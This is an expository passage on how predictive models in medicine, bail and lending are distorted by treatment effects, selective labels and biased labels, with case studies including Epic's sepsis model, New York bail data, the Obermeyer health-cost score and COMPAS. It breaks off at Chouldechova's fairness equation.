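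*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an independent test of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's own figure. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues repeat these figures in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) as an example of a widely used tool that performed poorly. Part of the gap came from differences in how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and of little clinical use.

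In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then examined how well the model did before doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the same centre, 4.9 per cent of them with sepsis. They counted four kinds of order as signs that staff already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

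| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before staff ordered a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did worst when Kamran and colleagues excluded every score produced after a doctor ordered blood cultures or a lactate test. Its AUC was then 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Doctors order these tests when they begin to suspect sepsis, so much of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' suspicions, as recorded in their orders.

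Epic's model may also have done worse early in a stay because the record then contains less information of any kind, which should hurt every model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On these figures, more than half of the drop in Epic's model may be due to the difficulty of early prediction. The rest is consistent with the model relying on doctors' decisions, but the comparison involves only two models at one hospital.

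Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which combines many decision trees, and hospitals can fit it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old version did worse at every site. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

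This is a large improvement, but doctors' decisions still affect the test. To count as a sepsis case, a patient had to have both a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics, so the study contains no cases of untreated sepsis. The hospitals were also already using the new alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders could help make the patient a recorded case that the model had "predicted". The researchers consider this a minor problem because the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, and the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the new version arrived.

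A silent test, in which staff don't see the scores, avoids that loop. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version this way on 198,494 visits to one health system's hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 on the definition used to train the model. It did not fall when they removed scores from after the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate order. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, although it may still depend on them somewhat.

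Even a correct prediction of the recorded onset of sepsis can come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition, which Epic used to train the new version.

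Better prediction also does not establish that patients live longer. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested such a benefit for Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after the alerts began, but staff who look harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody is saved. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new one.

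### How a harmful model can look better after deployment

In the asthma example, the mistake would eventually have shown up in the hospital's records. Once the hospital started sending asthma patients home, 20 per cent of them would die while the model still ranked them as the safest group, and its AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45. Other models cause harm while their measured accuracy rises, as in the radiotherapy case described earlier, where a hospital withdrew treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours.

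In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy. After six months, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. The model predicts these rates correctly and has an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the better outlook, those with slow-growing tumours, although these tumours hardly respond to it. Their treatment has not changed, so 60 of them still survive, but only 20 of the untreated patients with fast-growing tumours do. Twenty more people have died, and the AUC has risen to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates now differ more.

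Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They prove that if a treatment never harms patients and a hospital uses the model to reserve the treatment for those with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC cannot fall after deployment, regardless of how accurate it was beforehand. In simulations with plausible treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

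A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. A score might correctly separate people with a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack from people with a 10 per cent risk. If doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk, both groups will have heart attacks at the same rate. The score will then no longer distinguish between them, and its AUC will drop to 0.5. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a tool that had helped prevent half of the heart attacks in the high-risk group.

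A change in AUC is therefore uninterpretable without knowing how doctors treated patients before the model arrived and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the combinations:

| Who receives treatment under the model | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
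| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies to a simplified world in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. It proves that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. The conditions are plausible, however, since doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid burdening patients who have a poor outlook with treatment that seems futile.

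In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours and the hospital now observes 20 per cent. The usual response is to refit the model to recent data, which is dangerous here because the updated model would predict 20 per cent, match the new records, and give the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment.

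*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar problem with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, and a model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Without ECMO, even fewer of them may survive. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

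Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend watching patients' outcomes and changes in treatment as well as accuracy. Comparing death rates before and after deployment can mislead, since other things in a hospital change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomized trial the best test, in which some care providers are randomly given access to the model and their patients' outcomes are compared with those of the other providers' patients. Such a trial directly measures the effect of using the model, so no one has to estimate what would have happened without treatment.

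### Bail scores from before court reminders

The pneumonia models underestimated risk because the patients in their training data had received treatment that new patients with low scores would not get. Bail scores can overestimate risk when a court introduces help that the people in the training data never had.

Many people miss a court hearing because they forget the date or cannot get there. Courts can reduce missed hearings with text-message reminders, transport and other support. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that risk tools trained on records from older bail systems do not account for such reforms. They call the results "zombie predictions" because the tools keep predicting behaviour under conditions that no longer exist. This could affect many defendants, since more than 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use pretrial risk tools, according to a 2019 count that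 Liu and colleagues cite.

Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants with a certain score missed a hearing before reminders were introduced, and that reminders cut this to 15 per cent. The court requires close supervision for anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. If it relies on the old figure, it will closely supervise the whole group, although the group's risk is now below the threshold. Because every defendant will get reminders, the court needs the risk with reminders rather than the untreated risk, E[Y(0) | X]. It cannot learn the risk with reminders from records in which nobody received them.

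If reminders reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, the ranking of defendants stays correct and the court can reset its thresholds, much as New York City did with its bail tool. But reminders probably help forgetful people more than people determined to stay away. If one defendant's risk falls from 30 to 10 per cent and another's only from 25 to 24 per cent, the old score still ranks the first defendant as riskier, and no change to the threshold can correct the ranking.

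Reforms also change what the features mean. The Public Safety Assessment counts a defendant's past missed hearings, but missing one after several reminders may reveal more about a person than missing one after a single letter sent months earlier. A model fitted to older records gives both the same weight.

The damage from outdated scores depends on how well the local support works and whether the court has refitted its tool since introducing it. This argument shows the likely direction of the error but not its size. It is hard to count the people affected because, as Liu and colleagues point out, courts often adopt risk tools alongside other reforms, which obscures what caused a change in the jail population.

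New data should gradually correct the scores of defendants whom judges release, since the records will show how often they appear in court when they get reminders. Courts will have no such record for defendants whom judges jail because of an outdated score.

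## Outcomes recorded only for people who were released or given a loan

Courts do not know how the defendants they jailed would have behaved if released, and banks do not know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Outcomes are recorded only for people whom an earlier judge released or an earlier lender approved, and researchers call these outcomes selective labels. In the hospital examples, treatment changed the recorded outcomes, whereas here part of the population has no recorded outcome.

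### What a model learns from half of the defendants

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, with the same age, charge and number of missed hearings. The judge releases 50 of them for reasons that nobody writes down, such as a relative who promises to drive the defendant to court. Five of those released (10 per cent) fail to appear. If the judge had also released the other 50, 20 of them (40 per cent) would have failed to appear. The true risk for people with this record is therefore 25 per cent.

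These data include outcomes only for the first 50 people, so a model trained on them predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone with this record. A calibration check will not reveal the mistake, because it uses the same 50 people. If the court then releases everyone with a predicted risk below 20 per cent, it will release all 100, and 25 will fail to appear.

The true risk is a weighted average:

true risk = share released × risk of the released + share jailed × risk of the jailed

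The records contain every number on the right-hand side except the last. If the judge had decided by coin toss, both halves would have had a risk of 25 per cent and the model would have been correct. If the judge had jailed people for looking nervous, and nervous people were more reliable, the model would have overestimated the risk. The direction of the error depends on how well judges' unrecorded reasons predict risk.

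### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York bail using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final test and based their reported results on the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6 per cent of these defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers used failure to appear as the label. Their features were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed hearings, but not race. They fitted a model made of many small decision trees to the released defendants.

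Judges released 48.5 per cent of the people the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have recognised the risk and still thought jail too harsh, so these figures do not prove that they misjudged it.

To separate the two explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants on average, and the recorded characteristics bore this out. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The comparison then takes three steps:

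1. Start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, all of whom have a recorded outcome.
2. On paper, jail the riskiest of them according to the model, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Count the missed hearings among those who remain free, and compare the result with what the stricter judges achieved.

This comparison does not require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. The second group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent. The model could have matched the judges' reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. It would have selected all the additional defendants from the riskiest 12 per cent, whereas the judges selected only a third of theirs from that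 group.

The comparison assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing unrecorded signs of risk. If they were better, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the model's measured performance would partly reflect the judges' skill. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on defendants whom lenient judges had released. It predicted outcomes about as well for people released by stricter judges as for those released by lenient ones, so the researchers found no sign that lenient judges had this advantage.

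### How much the gains depend on guesses about jailed defendants

A tool that ranks all defendants will also recommend releasing some whom judges jailed. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned those people the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, which is the step that goes wrong in the example of the 100 defendants. They illustrate the danger with a case in which judges never release young people with gang tattoos and the data do not record tattoos. The simulation then assigns every young defendant the risk of those without tattoos.

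On this basis, the model could reduce failures to appear by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the share of defendants jailed by about 42 per cent, from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent, without increasing failures to appear.

The researchers then assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than the model predicted. At each level of predicted risk, they left the prediction unchanged for a share of defendants equal to the share the most lenient judges had released. If the model released more than that share, they multiplied the predicted risk of the additional defendants by a factor greater than one.

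| Assumed risk of the additional people released | Fewer failures to appear, same number jailed | Fewer people jailed, same failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Twice as high | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times as high | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Certain to fail to appear | 14.4% | 18.5% |

Much of the gain remains even under the harshest assumption, mainly because most of it comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. The last row is not a true worst case, because it still relies on the predictions for the share that lenient judges released. All the figures also assume that judges would follow every recommendation, so they show what a tool could achieve rather than what a court should expect. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, the corresponding gains were smaller, at 18.8 and 24.5 per cent. That dataset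 does not identify judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison of strict and lenient judges.

The model might also have achieved its gains by worsening some other outcome that judges care about, which would be an omitted payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several possibilities while keeping the number of people in jail the same. Although trained only on failure to appear, the model also reduced rearrests by 11.1 per cent and arrests for violent crimes by 15 per cent. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1 per cent of the people it jailed, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. The reduction in failures to appear stayed at 24.6 per cent when the model had to match the judges' racial proportions, and was still 23.0 per cent when it had to release all groups at equal rates. The gains also persisted when the model had to stay within the jail space available in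 each quarter, and when the researchers trained it on earlier years and tested it on 2013.

They could not check whether judges wanted to spare people with jobs or families, because the data record neither. Instead they point to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines, which suggests that they had not been deliberately trading risk against other goals. This is weak evidence, since a judge may follow official guidelines even when the guidelines omit something the judge values.

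Kleinberg and colleagues also built a second model that predicted, from the recorded facts alone, whom judges would jail. If 6.6 percentage points more defendants had been jailed, following this model's predictions would have cut failures to appear by 13.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent under the judges' own choices. The unrecorded factors that made judges depart from their usual pattern, whether a defendant's demeanour or their own mood, therefore seem to have made their decisions worse on average. If so, selective labels distorted the New York model much less than they do in the example of the 100 defendants.

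### Judges who override a score

An average across judges can hide those who know something useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already used a bail tool. They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges rejected 12 per cent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

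For each judge, the researchers measured the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, among the defendants the judge released. They compared it with the rate the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because the tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed, they again had to estimate missing outcomes.

They did this by drawing a line through the judges' results. For all defendants whose score was below some cut-off, they plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate of those released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes would be missing. This works if cases reach judges more or less at random and the line continues in the same direction beyond the data. Some judges released more than 95 per cent of defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend it far.

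Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Overall, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Most judges decided too few cases to be reliably placed in either group, but judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

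Selection in this city may have run in the opposite direction from the example of the 100 defendants. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among released defendants, while the rate for all defendants, estimated from the line, was 14.7 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the jailed defendants were less likely to commit misconduct if released than the defendants who were actually released, although the difference is close to the margin of error. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would also raise the number of cases from about 13 per 100 defendants, with 83 per cent released, to about 15.

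The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and used the recorded features in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked:

- Weak signals: the worse judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact says much about risk. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that do predict misconduct, such as a charge of violence against an adult.
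- Recent shocks: after a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts. The better judges hardly reacted.
- Needs: in a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

The better judges also demanded money bail less often and ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol more often. Some of their advantage may come from changing what defendants did rather than predicting it. If so, adding their information to the tool would capture only part of the benefit. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding it anyway, and they argue that no single rule on overrides can suit every judge. The evidence on how the better judges think is only suggestive, but it shows that unrecorded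 information can improve one judge's decisions and worsen another's.

### What happened to the refused applicants?

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) point out in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that a loan has an outcome only if the bank approves the application and the applicant accepts the terms. Both the bank and the applicant may act on information that is missing from the file.

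Lenders try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version gives them the default rate of accepted applicants with similar files. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and a loan officer approves the 60 who seem to have secure jobs, without recording why. Three of the 60 default (5 per cent), and 12 of the 40 refused would have defaulted (30 per cent). The bank assigns all 100 a default risk of 5 per cent, although the rate would be 15 per cent if they all received loans.

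If the bank replaces the officer with a score and approves everyone scored below 10 per cent, 15 of the 100 will default instead of 3. The old loans performed well because the officer screened the applicants, and the new system omits that screening.

A second method is to check whether refused applicants repaid their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did in their mortgage study. This provides information about the refused group, but it assumes a known link between defaulting on those debts and whether the applicant would have defaulted on the refused loan. The refusal may weaken that link, since someone without a mortgage payment has more money left for the credit card bill.

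Rambachan and colleagues examined personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If they ignored unrecorded reasons behind the loan decisions, the bank's benchmark score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong those reasons would have to be for this difference to disappear. They also built new scores under different assumptions about the refused applicants. These scores differed considerably in which applicants they rated as high risk, so the choice of assumption could determine who gets a loan.

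### Bounds in place of a single estimate

The standard correction for missing outcomes is reweighting, as in the asthma example. With 50 of the 100 defendants released, each released defendant counts twice, so the 5 failures to appear become 10 in 100. The estimated rate is still 10 per cent, because reweighting fails when the judge's reasons are not recorded. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting with a second set of weights, for tools that move to a place with a different mix of people.

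Someone who suspects such reasons can calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. The true risk is 5 per cent if none of the 50 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, and 55 per cent if all of them would have. Calculating these bounds requires no assumption about the judge's reasons, but they are often too wide to be useful. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

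Data from a second, more lenient judge can narrow the range. Suppose this judge receives 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. The other 20 could add anything from 0 to 20 failures, so the true risk lies between 12 and 32 per cent. If cases are assigned to the two judges at random, this range also applies to the first judge's defendants. The method relies on that assumption instead of one about the judges' reasons for their decisions.

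Drawing a straight line through the two judges' results gives a single estimate instead. The misconduct rate rises from 10 per cent at a release rate of 50 per cent to 15 per cent at a release rate of 80 per cent, so the line gives a rate of about 18 per cent if everyone is released. The true figure is 25 per cent, because the last 20 defendants are much riskier than the line implies. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis of the mid-Atlantic city, drawing the line only as far as the most lenient judge and using bounds for the defendants beyond that point. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool, so their main result does not depend much on extending the line past the most lenient judge.

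Bounds can sometimes settle a practical question even when they are wide. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a tool could be replaced by one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how equally the two groups receive each decision. For some tools, they can construct a replacement that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. With other measures, they must assume that the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing. Their draft is preliminary and does not yet apply the method to real data.

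### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Between trusting the records completely and assuming nothing lies sensitivity analysis, which asks how the answer changes as a hidden factor becomes stronger. Rambachan and colleagues limit how much the risk of the people without an outcome can differ from the risk of the people with one, when both have the same features. In the bail example:

true risk = 10% + 0.5 × (risk of the jailed − risk of the released)

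The court's decision to release everyone with this record is right only if the jailed defendants are at most 20 points riskier than those released, which keeps the true risk at or below 20 per cent. In the example the difference is 30 points, so the decision is wrong. The court cannot learn this from the data, but it can use the calculation to see what it would have to believe in order to rely on the score. A limit on the difference can come from repayment of other debts, differences between judges, or expert opinion.

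Another approach limits how strongly the hidden factor influenced the decision. Its strength, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which a person's true odds of release can differ from the odds suggested by the record. In the example, half of the defendants went free, so the recorded odds are 1 to 1. The calculation for Γ = 2 runs as follows:

1. Each person's true odds of release lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the probability lies between one third and two thirds.
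2. Each released person therefore stands for between 1.5 and 3 people, and all of them together must stand for 100.
3. The 5 people who failed to appear stand for between 7.5 and 15 people, so the true risk is between 7.5 and 15 per cent.

With Γ = 1, which means assuming no hidden factor, the estimate is 10 per cent. With Γ = 4, the range is 6.25 to 25 per cent, which only just includes the true figure. An analyst who chose Γ = 2 because it sounded cautious would have reported a range that excludes the true figure. The method also requires that everyone had some chance of release, so no value of Γ is large enough if judges never free anyone with a gang tattoo.

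### Scores built for the worst case

In *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) build a risk score using sensitivity analysis, which is usually used to test a finished score. Their motivating example is services for homeless people, where a caseworker may learn in conversation that a client has suffered domestic violence, find that client housing, and never record the reason. The people left without housing then include fewer victims of violence, so a score trained on their outcomes underestimates how badly such victims would fare without help.

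For each candidate score, their method finds the weights allowed by a chosen Γ under which the score fits worst. It then picks the candidate whose worst fit is best. The reweighted group must also have the same mix of recorded features as the whole population, which rules out many implausible cases.

Edmonds and colleagues add an assumption that caseworkers' unrecorded knowledge improved their decisions on average, but report that their method can be used without it where it does not hold. The assumption may be reasonable for housing, but it would have been wrong for most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

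They tested the method on 15 public datasets with complete outcomes. They hid some outcomes, using a rule that made people with good outcomes more likely to go untreated and so stay in the data. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual rates. The robust score uses a Γ of about 7.

| Odds of staying in the data, good outcome compared with bad | Ordinary reweighting | Robust score | All outcomes known |
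|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.050 |
| 7 times as high | 0.146 | 0.121 | 0.050 |
| 20 times as high | 0.201 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| 55 times as high | 0.253 | 0.177 | 0.050 |

The robust score does better when the hidden factor is strong, but when there is no hidden factor, its error is almost twice that of ordinary reweighting. Even at its best, it is far less accurate than a score trained on all the outcomes. The researchers also knew how strong the hidden factor was because they had created it, whereas a housing agency would have to rely on experts' estimates.

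The remaining option is to collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of losses in the worst cases that is compatible with selective labels, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much each would narrow that range for its cost. A lender could use such a ranking to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some defaults in exchange for better data. A court can't as easily release people it considers dangerous to collect data, so bail research will probably continue to depend on differences between judges.

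## Medical cost used for medical need, and arrest used for crime

Even if courts and banks could record an outcome for every person they jailed or refused, their tools would still fail if that outcome were a poor measure of what they wanted to know. This systematic error is called label bias. The best-documented case is the American health score mentioned earlier, which predicted patients' medical costs instead of how ill they were.

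### What the care-management score was for

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex needs. These provide dedicated nurses to coordinate treatment and reserve extra primary-care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

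*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these scores at a large academic hospital. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial score closely, but this team had its inputs, predictions and label, along with the patients' later medical records. The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

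The hospital wanted to know which patients would benefit most from extra care. Health systems simplify this causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The score's manufacturer simplified it further by using total medical spending in the following year as the label. The features came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

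Cost seemed a reasonable choice. Sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record every payment, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. Using cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Patients with equal scores and unequal illness

To test the score, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

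Blood tests and other measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, a difference associated in earlier trials with a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality.

The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. Whenever a white patient just above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they gave the place to the Black patient, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

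That figure measures how far the score had misjudged illness. No real tool could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used patients' health in the year after the score, which nobody could have known when the hospital selected patients. The simulation also counted every chronic condition equally.

### Why accurate cost predictions misjudged health

The score predicted its label, medical cost, well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked calibration by race would have concluded that the score was fair.

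Cost was a poor measure of need because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

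Suppose a year of care costs $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 per condition for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five each cost $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give them the same score, so a more accurate model or a larger dataset would not change this.

Black patients at this hospital had higher average costs than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker. Only a comparison at the same level of health shows that less was spent on Black patients.

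All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport or take time off work, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently. Black patients may also have less trust in the health system. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data cannot show how much each factor contributed.

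### What happened with other labels

The researchers next trained three models in the same way on different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. None used race. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

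| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models are similarly accurate by the usual measures, and a hospital could defend any of them, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first to the last. A hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions would select patients who account for less of its future spending but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Since care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, the switch seems to give up little of the programme's potential savings.

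Doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

### The repair and what is known since

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

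The 84 per cent reduction in bias came from an experiment on past data. It shows that a new label can remove most of the bias, but it is not evidence about the scores hospitals use today. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better version, which they hoped would reach hospitals in a later release. They also offered free help to other developers, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study.

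In 2020 another company, the consulting firm Milliman, described testing its own MARA health scores for racial bias, using measures similar to those in the hospital study. MARA does not use past costs as a feature, because poor care can lead to heavy spending on patients who are not especially ill. That removes one distorted input, but a score can still be biased if its label is distorted.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) used data released by Obermeyer's team to measure how often high cost and poor health did not coincide. The error rates differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. One likely reason is that nurses who watch patients closely arrange more care, so enrolled patients cost more than equally ill patients who are not enrolled. A cost score trained on such records could favour patients already in the programme.

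A health label can be biased too, because someone has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the record. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes for every group, and the error was especially large for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If other chronic conditions are underdiagnosed in the same way, the comparison at the hospital may have understated how much sicker the Black patients were.

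### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, groups the scores into low (1 to 4), medium and high risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked what had happened to them two years later. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and counts both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

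| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not rearrested (false alarms) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those rearrested (misses) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the last row, which show that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Academic critics of ProPublica added that COMPAS was well calibrated by race.

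Both descriptions of the data were correct. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed, the four rows are linked by an equation:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − miss rate)

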